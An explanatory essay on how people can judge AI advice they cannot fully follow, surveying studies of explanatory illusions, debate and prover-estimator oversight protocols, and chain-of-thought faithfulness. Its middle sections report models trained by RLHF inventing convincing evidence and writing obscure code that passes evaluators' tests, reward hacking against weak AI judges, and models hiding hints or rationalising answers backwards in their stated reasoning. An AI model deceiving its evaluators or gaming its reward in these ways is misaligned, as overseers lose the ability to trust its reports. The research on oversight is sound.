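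A superhuman insight may be unavoidably obscure to its readers, so obscurity shouldn't count heavily against it. But a good imitation is just as obscure, so readers have to rely almost entirely on the model's track record on similar questions. Being right about historical dates is no reason to give a model the benefit of the doubt on its theory of pipe bursts.

### Mistaking familiarity for understanding

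Readers can also misjudge how well they have understood an explanation. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood the workings of 48 items, including zips and can openers. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again, their ratings fell. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as capital cities.

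Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the illusion again in three preregistered studies with 607 people. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that the illusion may arise because people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, report that explaining one thing also exposes the illusion about something unrelated, so the drop in confidence does not always come from finding a particular gap.

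Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) argue in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* that scientists have illusions of understanding too, and that a model that predicts well can make them worse. In the 1690s Isaac Newton correctly calculated which of three outcomes with dice was the most likely, but the reason he gave would have led to wrong answers in slightly different problems. Shiffrin and colleagues also describe an illusion in which a person who hears an explanation assumes that the speaker understands the matter well and that the explanation is correct and complete.

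An engineer who thinks the AI's theory of pipe bursts makes sense could therefore try to write out, from memory, how the order of the pumps leads to a broken pipe. If they get stuck, they understood the theory less well than they thought. The theory may still be true, just as zips work even when people can't explain how.

### Language models as judges of profundity

A reader who doubts their own impression and asks another model whether an answer is deep may get an inflated rating. In *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness*, Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 and several smaller models rate the profundity of the random sentences and Chopra's tweets from the second study by Pennycook and colleagues. GPT-4's average rating was 3.70, compared with 2.56 from people. Newly generated sentences made little difference to the results, so the models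 were not simply recalling published material.

GPT-4 still ranked the three types of statement in the same order as people did, with mundane statements at the bottom and motivational quotations at the top, but it rated all of them too generously. Asking it to reason step by step didn't help, but showing it one or three examples of how to rate statements brought its ratings of the empty ones down to the human level. The version of the open model Llama-2 trained on human feedback gave higher ratings than the version without that training. This fits the worry that such training makes models too agreeable, though it compares only two versions of one model. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, so their ratings are a poor guide to how current models would do.

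Herrera-Berg and colleagues count any average rating below 3 as a judgement that a statement is not profound, so they conclude that people saw through the same sentences that Pennycook and colleagues thought had largely fooled them. The two groups disagree partly about what rating is high enough to count as finding a statement profound. Moving that threshold changes how many empty statements are classed as profound, but also how many good ones are.

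### The missing comparison with real insight

None of these experiments measured how often a real superhuman insight would seem deep. The meaningful statements they used were motivational quotations and ordinary psychological explanations, which any participant could follow. The ratios of 1.4 and 3 therefore apply to telling ordinary good sense from empty statements. The ratio could be lower for claims the reader can't follow, and could even fall below 1 if true insights often sound dull or absurd while empty statements sound wise.

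Empty AI advice may also be harder to see through than these statements. A random sentence about "exponential space time events" doesn't answer anyone's question, but a language model can fit its text to the reader's problem and defend it when challenged. Experiments in which an AI argues for a wrong answer are closer to that situation. On the other hand, Eriksson's participants were paid 50 cents for a task that took about five minutes, and people with more at stake might read more carefully.

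Researchers could fill part of the gap with claims that specialists can check but novices can't. They could take true results from advanced mathematics, swap key terms to make false or meaningless versions, and have mathematicians confirm which statements are true. People without mathematical training would then rate how deep each statement seems. The true results would stand in for superhuman insights, and dividing the share of true results that seemed deep by the share of altered versions that did would give the likelihood ratio.

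## Experiments in which AI argues and a less informed judge decides

Researchers have measured how often an AI's arguments for wrong answers persuade people, and whether it helps to have a second AI argue the other side.

### How training for approval can mislead people

Most chatbots go through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and further training pushes the chatbot towards answers with high predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes answers more accurate or only more convincing.

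In their question-answering task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage, but it was about 5,000 tokens (nearly 4,000 words) long and they had three minutes. In the programming task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators earned more for correct decisions.

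Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model once on people's ratings of similar arguments and once on the general preferences of chatbot users. They had too few human ratings for programming. Their evaluators mostly relied on simple tests, so they instead rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests.

| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved, before → after | Evaluators' error rate, before → after |
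|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models barely became more accurate. After the first kind of training, evaluators were less accurate than a coin toss. Their approval also became weaker evidence that an answer was correct. Even if they had approved every correct answer, the likelihood ratio of an approval would have been at most 2.4 before this training (1/0.410) and 1.5 after it (1/0.651). For programs, the maximum fell from 3.4 to 2.1.

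Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the trained version invented more convincing evidence, such as plausible statistics. It also stuck to one answer, whereas the untrained version sometimes argued for both. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to read, so evaluators resorted to running tests. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote, but only 26.8% of the full set of tests.

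In a comparison run, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead. Accuracy rose, human approval rose only slightly or fell, and approval of wrong answers rose much less than in the main experiment. On the reading questions, the model trained for correctness gave such unconvincing explanations that evaluators often chose "not sure". Correctness and persuasiveness are therefore separate skills, and which one a model learns depends on what its training rewards.

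These were small models from 2023 and early 2024, and evaluators with more time might have caught more errors. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found the same pattern in a more capable model with an AI judge in place of people. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics and used a weaker model to decide which solutions to reward. The rewards kept rising, but the share of correct solutions peaked early and then fell, and the judge became worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. With an even weaker judge, this happened sooner.

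### Length, confidence and flattery

Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed AI answers that were assertive, long or flattering. Their own experiment didn't vary these features separately, so it can't show how much each contributed. The evidence on length is clearer for AI judges. In early runs by Kenton and colleagues, a model that criticised solutions learned to write longer and longer criticisms, and soon won almost every time because the judge favoured length. A limit of 150 words or fewer stopped this but kept the critic from explaining complicated objections properly.

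The bias towards flattery is present in the training data. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues on a set of human ratings collected by Anthropic. Raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, and training on such preferences sometimes made models less truthful. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering.

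Readers can remove some of these cues by asking for the answer in a hundred words, without first giving their own opinion. This leaves less to impress them, but doesn't make the answer more likely to be true.

### Settling a large question through one small step

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AIs should argue before a human judge. The AIs take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which AI gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

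Someone who watches an argument gets what Goldman called indirect argumentative justification, which a skilled debater can fake. Irving and colleagues wanted the debate to end at a statement the judge could check directly. One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose an AI called Alice claims that there are 26 from 1 to 100, when there are 25. The judge can add and test one number, but doesn't want to test a hundred. Alice has to split its count into two halves, and a second AI, Bob, picks the half it thinks is wrong.

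| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How Alice splits it | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 15 in 1–50, 11 in 51–100 | 51–100 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 6 in 51–75, 5 in 76–100 | 76–100 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 2 in 76–88, 3 in 89–100 | 89–100 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 in 89–94, 1 in 95–100 | 89–94 |
| 89–94 | 2 | 2 in 89–91, 0 in 92–94 | 89–91 |
| 89–91 | 2 | 1 in 89–90, 1 at 91 | 91 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 91 is prime. The judge divides 91 by 7, gets 13, and rules for Bob. If Alice had given the true count, Alice could have split every range correctly, and Bob would have ended up disputing a true statement. For numbers up to a million, about 20 rounds would be enough.

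Irving and colleagues express the general idea in the language of computer science. Let H be a quick test that the judge can carry out, and q the question. With one AI, the judge can confirm an answer x only if H(q, x) accepts it. With two, Alice wins if

there is an x such that, for every reply y, H(q, x, y) accepts

The judge never has to consider every y, because Bob has an incentive to find the most damaging one. More rounds let the judge settle harder questions. With enough rounds and perfect play by both debaters, the judge can settle every problem in a class called PSPACE, which covers problems that may take an enormous number of steps to solve but need only a moderate amount of memory.

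However, the judge has to wait until the debate ends. In another of their examples, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds better until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob then replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after Alice's objection would wrongly pick Alaska.

### Flaws that neither side can find

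Bob could win the argument about primes because it knew which half was wrong. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that debaters often can't identify the flaw in this way. They had run debates on physics problems with people as both debaters and judges, and had already found ways to counter several dishonest tactics. For example, if a debater exploited an ambiguous word, the opponent could ask a saved copy of that debater what the word meant. But a dishonest debater could still build a long argument with a fatal error that nobody could locate, which they called the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

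For example, a quick test can show that a very large number is not prime without revealing what divides it. Suppose Alice falsely claims that such a number is prime, splits the possible divisors into ten ranges, and says that none of the ten contains a divisor. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false, but neither Bob nor Alice knows which. To find out, they would have to find a divisor, and no known method is fast enough for numbers of this size.

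Barnes and Christiano think a judge might learn to recognise this trick, but the physics arguments looked just like honest ones. In their method for building the dishonest arguments, the debater picks a supporting claim that would be true if its answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It argues for that claim, then repeats the process. After many rounds it has several false but plausible claims to build on.

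A judge who checks only a few steps of a long argument learns little about whether it is sound. If one step of a thousand-step argument is false and the judge checks 20 at random, the chance of finding it is 2%. The false argument passes 98% of the time and a sound one always does, so passing the check favors soundness by a likelihood ratio of only 1.02. Long arguments also put an honest debater at a disadvantage. A judge who is 99% sure of each of a hundred independent steps should be only 37% sure that all of them hold (0.99¹⁰⁰), so a dishonest opponent can truthfully say that the argument probably contains a mistake.

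Barnes and Christiano argue that experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can write out a supporting argument that a layperson can check step by step. An AI that has learned subtle patterns from millions of examples may be in the same position as an expert whose knowledge comes from experience. A debate over its true answer could then be as long and inconclusive as a debate over a confabulated one.

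### Putting probabilities on the steps

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, still breaks the claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. Alice then chooses one and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and she gains only if she is right. They repeat the process on that smaller claim until they reach one a person can judge.

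Suppose Alice's argument has ten parts and one is false, but neither AI can tell which. Bob gives each part a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true part, where Bob's figure is off by only 0.1, and if Alice hides the flaw in the same way again, the error in the next round is about 0.01. Alice can't tell where Bob is wrong, so it can't benefit from the hidden flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities good enough for this, using not much more computation than Alice.

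The price is that some true arguments lose as well. An honest Alice is sure of winning only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the parts create only limited doubt about the conclusion. If each part's answer changes with a probability of at most ε, then

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

where a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take the example of a drug that two thirds of studies found effective. To overturn the majority, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. If those are chosen at random, each favourable study changes with probability 1/4 and the conclusion changes for certain, so ρ is 4. If the argument instead has ten steps that must all hold, one random failure is enough. Each step then changes with probability 1/10, so ρ is 10.

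An honest Alice is guaranteed an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the argument. With three levels, that is 1/256 for ρ = 4 and 1/10,000 for ρ = 10, so training would have to rely on a much smaller advantage for honesty when ρ = 10. Alice must also be able to answer every smaller claim correctly.

The method therefore suits conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence. If the AI's theory of pipe bursts depends on a long chain of delicate inferences, it could lose even if it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose to reject such arguments because their rules provide no way to separate the true ones from the false ones. An earlier preprint on hidden mistakes in arguments had an unnoticed error in its main theorem until three of the present authors found and fixed it.

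### Debates about a story the judge can't read

To test whether debate works in practice, researchers need questions with known answers and judges who don't know them. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two copies of a model read a science-fiction story of about 7,000 tokens and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge saw the question, the two answers and three rounds of argument, but not the story. The debaters could quote from the story, and software marked each quotation as genuine or unverified.

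Khan and colleagues compared this with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge questions it. The AI argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the judge in consultancy is in the same position as anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

People who saw only the question and the answers were right 60% of the time. Consultancy raised this to 78% and debate to 88%. AI judges were right 48%, 54% and 76% of the time in the same three conditions. A judge who is right 88% of the time, whichever answer is true, accepts true answers about seven times as often as false ones.

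Khan and colleagues made the AIs more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one a model rated most convincing. With more persuasive consultants, AI judges became less accurate, because the extra skill helped most when the consultant was wrong. The judges became more accurate with more persuasive debaters, because the debater arguing for the true answer gained more from the extra skill. Lying therefore seemed harder than refuting a lie in this setting.

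Human judges also had a fair idea of when they were right. In Khan and colleagues' study, judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and 94% of their verdicts on those questions were correct. Letting judges ask questions during the debate made no difference.

Earlier experiments with similar texts had gone less well. Kenton and colleagues recount that Parrish and others ran one- and two-turn debates between people in 2022, and that these didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. In 2023, Julian Michael and others found that debates between skilled people helped judges, but debates between copies of GPT-4 didn't.

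### Debates with nothing hidden

The results are weaker when the judge can see everything the debaters can. An earlier paper from Kenton's group, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), had weaker models judge stronger ones on tasks including mathematics, coding and logic. Debate still beat consultancy, but when no text was hidden from the judge, it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. The paper also warns that consultancy is easy to beat when half the consultants have to defend a wrong answer. When the AI could choose its own side, judges followed it less often in debate than in consultancy. They therefore accepted fewer of its wrong answers, but were slightly less accurate when it was right.

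Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, made the comparison fairer by never forcing a model to defend an answer it had not chosen. One model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In three of the five pairs of models they tested, the critic raised the judge's score (an average of its performance on correct and incorrect solutions) by 7 to 16 percentage points, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairs, the critic made no measurable difference.

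The critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and only if the judge checked the criticism instead of summarising it. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, judges checked much less after receiving criticism. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. They also found that further rounds of argument helped no more than a single criticism. The water authority could easily apply this by asking another model for the weakest step in the pipe theory and then checking that step itself, without treating the objection alone as evidence against the theory.

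Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the most recent large test with people, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They collected 507 judgements on ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft. About half of the participants started with a false belief about their topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. All participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

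| Study | Judge | Text hidden from the judge? | Correct without debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | People | Yes | 60% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI | Yes | 48% | 76% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | No | 41% | 58% |
| Carro and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | No | 85% | 90% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | No | 85% | 79% |
| Carro and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | No | 72% | 48% |

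The rise from 41% to 58% among people who heard a debate is statistically significant, and people who heard a single consultant didn't improve (51% before, 49% after). But the debate group started below 50%, so a debate that left everyone guessing would also have raised its score. The percentages imply about 90 people in that group, too few to show that 58% is better than guessing. Taken at face value, 58% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of only 1.4, compared with about 7 in the experiment with hidden stories.

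Pooling several people's verdicts after the debate in a vote that gave confident judges more weight raised accuracy from 46% to 65%. Discussion among the judges added nothing. Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved significantly, Claude Sonnet 4 got worse by an amount that could be due to chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B became significantly worse. In some panels made up of copies of one model, outnumbered judges with the right answer gave it up more often than those with the wrong answer corrected theirs, which is the opposite of what Irving and colleagues hoped for.

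*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that the models instead work through their disagreement together, with the judge only verifying the result. A weak judge then doesn't have to choose between two sophisticated arguments. But if both models have learned the same mistake, they have no disagreement to resolve, and the judge sees them confidently agree on it.

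### Training models to be checked

Debate can also be part of training. Kenton and colleagues added a critic to their mathematics experiment and rewarded it when the judge rejected the solution. The judge's ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones then held roughly steady for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and no longer fell afterwards. The peak was 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model rewarded for true correctness. The gain in accuracy is small, but the stability is useful for questions without known answers, where nobody could tell when to stop training.

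The critic can be dishonest too. Kenton and colleagues think it will probably learn to fool the judge unless the rules restrain it, as their word limit did. They report that in a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and others, solutions improved but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

In another approach, which Elasky and colleagues describe as a *prover-verifier game*, Kirchner and others (2024) repeatedly trained a model to write solutions that a smaller model could evaluate. The aim is to make the reasoning easier to follow, which would turn some indirect checks into direct ones. Elasky and colleagues note that this training rewards clear reasoning, not true conclusions.

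Such training can reduce accuracy, because a correct solution that the small model can't follow gets a lower reward than one it can. Suppose a model could solve 80 problems out of 100, but 15 of those solutions need steps the small model can't follow. If the model learns to avoid those steps and finds no simpler route, it will solve only 65. The 15 it loses are the ones closest to superhuman insight. Readers who have to act on the answers may still find 65 solutions they can check more useful than 80 they can't.

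### Is a hidden text a fair stand-in for a gap in understanding?

Khan's judges could have answered the questions if they had been allowed to read the story. People with access to such stories get at least 89% of these questions right, about the same as the judges did after a debate. The judges lacked information, not ability, and genuine quotations gave them some of that information. A person who receives advice beyond their understanding may have all the relevant information and still be unable to use it.

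Khan and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that their result depends on verified quotations. Without them, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge could not detect it. Even the small experiment in the original paper by Irving and colleagues worked by revealing information. Two AIs chose which pixels of a handwritten digit to show a program that could see only six, and the program's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

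Elasky and colleagues point out that the advantage of debate shrinks when judges can read the passage, which suggests that some of the benefit came from finding evidence. The weaker results on tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge fit this explanation but don't prove it, because those experiments also used different questions, models and judges. Some of their AI judges were also already right about 85% of the time, which left little room to improve.

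Still, some real knowledge gaps are much like the one created by hiding a text from the judge. The water authority's engineers haven't read ten years of pump records and never will. If one AI says that bursts followed the night-time pump starts and another says that most came before them, each can cite log entries for an engineer to look up. Debate could help a great deal with claims like this, which take too long to check in full but consist of easy steps. But if the dispute is about how pressure waves combine at a joint, and no engineer can follow either side's account, the engineers can't settle it by looking up log entries.

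A fairer experiment would give judges and debaters the same material and vary only their training in the subject. First-year students and professors of hydraulics could judge the same debates with the same data. If debate helped the students only on questions that a reading in the data could settle, hidden-text experiments would be a poor guide to advice beyond human understanding.

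## Studies comparing an AI's stated reasons with how it reached its answer

The debate experiments measured whether judges ended up with the right answer. Someone who wants to learn from an AI's advice, or apply it somewhere new, also needs the right explanation. The water authority's new pump schedule might work just because it lowers the pressure, even if the AI says it works by reducing pressure waves from abrupt pump starts. A neighbouring town deciding whether to copy the schedule needs to know which explanation is right, because it might only have to lower its pressure.

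Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it describes the process that produced the answer. If the model derived the schedule from its theory of pressure waves, the schedule's success is some evidence for the theory. But if the model found the schedule another way and added the theory afterwards, the schedule would have worked just as well with a different theory.

### People who give false reasons for their choices

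Psychologists studied this problem in people first. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such tasks, the pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected word, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. The students could still recall the pairs, but they said they named Tide because it was the best-known brand or because their mother used it.

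Nisbett and Wilson also recount a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Maier, who asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. They typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint. Those who had earlier seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, all credited that one instead.

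Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly cause a choice like theirs, not by observing their own reasoning. Their explanations are therefore right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. However, the stockings experiment can't show that any particular shopper was wrong about their reason, because some would have preferred the right-hand pair wherever it lay.

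In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the person had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% when counting those they reported afterwards.

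Most of the others explained a choice they had never made. Some cited features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had picked the blonde woman. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices, so in this experiment a speaker's confidence was almost no help in judging whether the reason was real.

### Planting a hint and looking for it in the explanation

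Many current models write out a series of reasoning steps, called a *chain of thought* (CoT), before they answer. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that about a quarter of recent papers using chains of thought treat them as a way to interpret the model. Among medical papers, the share was 16 of 42.

To test whether a model's stated reasons reflect how it reached its answer, researchers ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint towards a different option, such as a remark that a professor favours it. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. They found that hints systematically changed models' answers without appearing in the explanations.

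In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave six kinds of hint to models trained to reason at length. According to Young, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so greater length didn't indicate that a model had disclosed the hint.

Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions. The models mentioned between 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of the hints that influenced their answers. This share depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between studies mean little.

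A reader who sees only the final answer learns much less than one who sees the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 AI models.

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the reasoning before the answer | 55.4% |
| In both the reasoning and the answer | 32.3% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
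| Nowhere | 11.8% |

The final answer mentioned the hint in only about a third of cases. Several leading developers show users a summary of the reasoning instead of the full text, so users may miss some of what the model wrote.

An AI's stated reasons may be less faithful when its answer is correct. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If other models behave similarly, hidden influences are most common behind good answers, the ones a reader would want to learn from.

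Readers can't easily look up how a current model compares on faithfulness. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results, but they measure and report faithfulness differently.

### Does leaving out a hint make the reasoning false?

Every explanation leaves something out, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) argues that failing to mention a hint doesn't by itself prove that the written reasoning was false. It found that an unmentioned hint can still change the model's answer by changing the written steps. The steps then helped produce the answer, and the text omits only what led the model to them.

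This defence is less reassuring for someone relying on the advice. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes how a hidden influence can work through many small choices about which consideration to raise next. Each step may be plausible, and a reader may find no logical error, because the bias lies in which true considerations the model included. For example, an AI that favoured the new pump schedule from the start could cite only the districts where pipes burst after a pump started.

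### How a model added 36 and 59

Planted hints can reveal an omission, but not how the model reached its answer. To learn that, researchers have to examine the network itself. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers did this while Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model of the time, added 36 and 59.

The researchers found that the model ran two calculations in parallel. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other found only the last digit, using a memorised rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer.

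When the researchers asked how it had reached 95, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but the researchers had traced a different one. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations written by people, but had to learn to calculate without such examples.

The researchers also tested whether the last-digit rule affected the model's output. In a different text, the model used the same rule to predict the year 1995. When they replaced the rule inside the network with one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

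The schoolbook explanation is still a good reason to believe that 36 plus 59 is 95, because anyone can follow it. A reader who can check the sum directly doesn't need the explanation to be faithful. It misleads only someone who uses it to predict what the model will do next. The schoolbook method works for numbers of any length, so that person might expect the model to add twenty-digit numbers just as reliably without writing out the steps. The method the researchers found may not be as reliable for numbers that long.

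In another example, the model's written working also didn't show how it had reached its answer. The researchers gave the model a problem that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that someone had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model couldn't calculate the cosine, so it worked backwards from 4 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. When the researchers suggested other answers, the model produced working that led to those instead. When the problem used the square root of 0.64, which the model could calculate, a wrong suggestion didn't change the result.

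These cases show that a mismatch can happen, but not how often. Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and that understanding the result takes people several hours, even for a short prompt. A less detailed method can cover more cases. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin used *probes*, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity. The probes predicted whether a model would use a hint before it had written any reasoning, and they were as accurate as another AI that had read the entire chain of thought.

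Superhuman insight may make this problem worse. Nisbett and Wilson expect people to report the cause of a judgement accurately when the real cause is one that people would find plausible. An insight beyond human reach may rest on a pattern nobody would think of, but a model that learned to explain from human writing will tend to give a familiar-sounding reason. An explanation that makes such an insight seem easy could therefore be a poor guide to how the model reached it.

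### When the working has to be written down

The model could add 36 and 59 without writing anything down, but a model does only a limited amount of calculation for each word or part of a word it produces. Many problems need more than that, so the model has to write down intermediate results and use them in later steps. These written steps are part of the calculation, so they should be harder to fake.

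The main evidence for this comes from *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, published in August 2025 by the AI evaluation group METR. METR selected mathematics problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts, then added a clue to the answer. If the model then got the problem right, it had almost certainly used the clue. The clues in Anthropic's earlier tests were so simple that models could use them without writing out any reasoning. METR added harder ones, such as a message that gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a Latin phrase.

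In 21,272 runs with clues that required written working, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue. This standard is generous, since METR counted the reasoning as faithful even if a model wrote that it had seen the sum in a dream and then did the sum correctly. When METR required models to mention the clue, they were not reliably faithful even with difficult clues. The result is strong evidence that the steps appear in the text, but the model may still misreport where they came from.

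METR also asked a second AI to decide, without seeing the clue, whether a model had used one or solved the problem itself. It caught 99.3% of the solutions that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others, so a solution that used a clue was about 26 times as likely to be flagged as one that didn't. But METR designed this detector to find one known kind of shortcut in mathematics, and a reader of novel advice may not know what to look for.

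In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (2026), Dhoot tested 11 newer models from six families on difficult science questions. When given simple hints, models chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint 3 to 38 percentage points more often than they chose that answer with no hint. GPT-5.5 had the largest increase. When the hints required calculation, the increase was at most 5 points. Dhoot points out that some models may have ignored the harder hints because they couldn't work them out, so the result doesn't show that the models were inclined to be open about using hints.

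Whether a task needs written working also depends on the model. Most models Dhoot tested needed it for a hint based on multiplying large numbers, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did not. The hint requires only the remainder after dividing the product by 4, which depends on the last two digits of each number. A model that finds such a shortcut may not need the long working a task seems to require. As models become able to do more without writing it down, evidence from older models will apply to fewer tasks.

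Researchers can test whether an answer depends on its written reasoning by changing the reasoning. According to Young, Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. The effect varied greatly between tasks. For example, if an AI still recommends the same pump schedule after an engineer reverses a crucial step in its argument, the recommendation probably didn't depend on that step.

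### Predicting how the model will answer a new case

A reader who wants to extend advice can also test an explanation without looking inside the model. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help someone predict how a model will answer a similar question. They asked 18 models to make judgements such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain them. Other models then predicted the answer for a patient who differed in one or two respects, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers measured the improvement as

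gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, a rise in accuracy from 75% to 83% removes 8 of the 25 percentage points of error, a gain of 32%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations contained information about how the models decided. A model's own explanation also helped more than one written by another model that gave the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that models have some access to their own decision-making, a kind of access that Nisbett and Wilson doubted people have.

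However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

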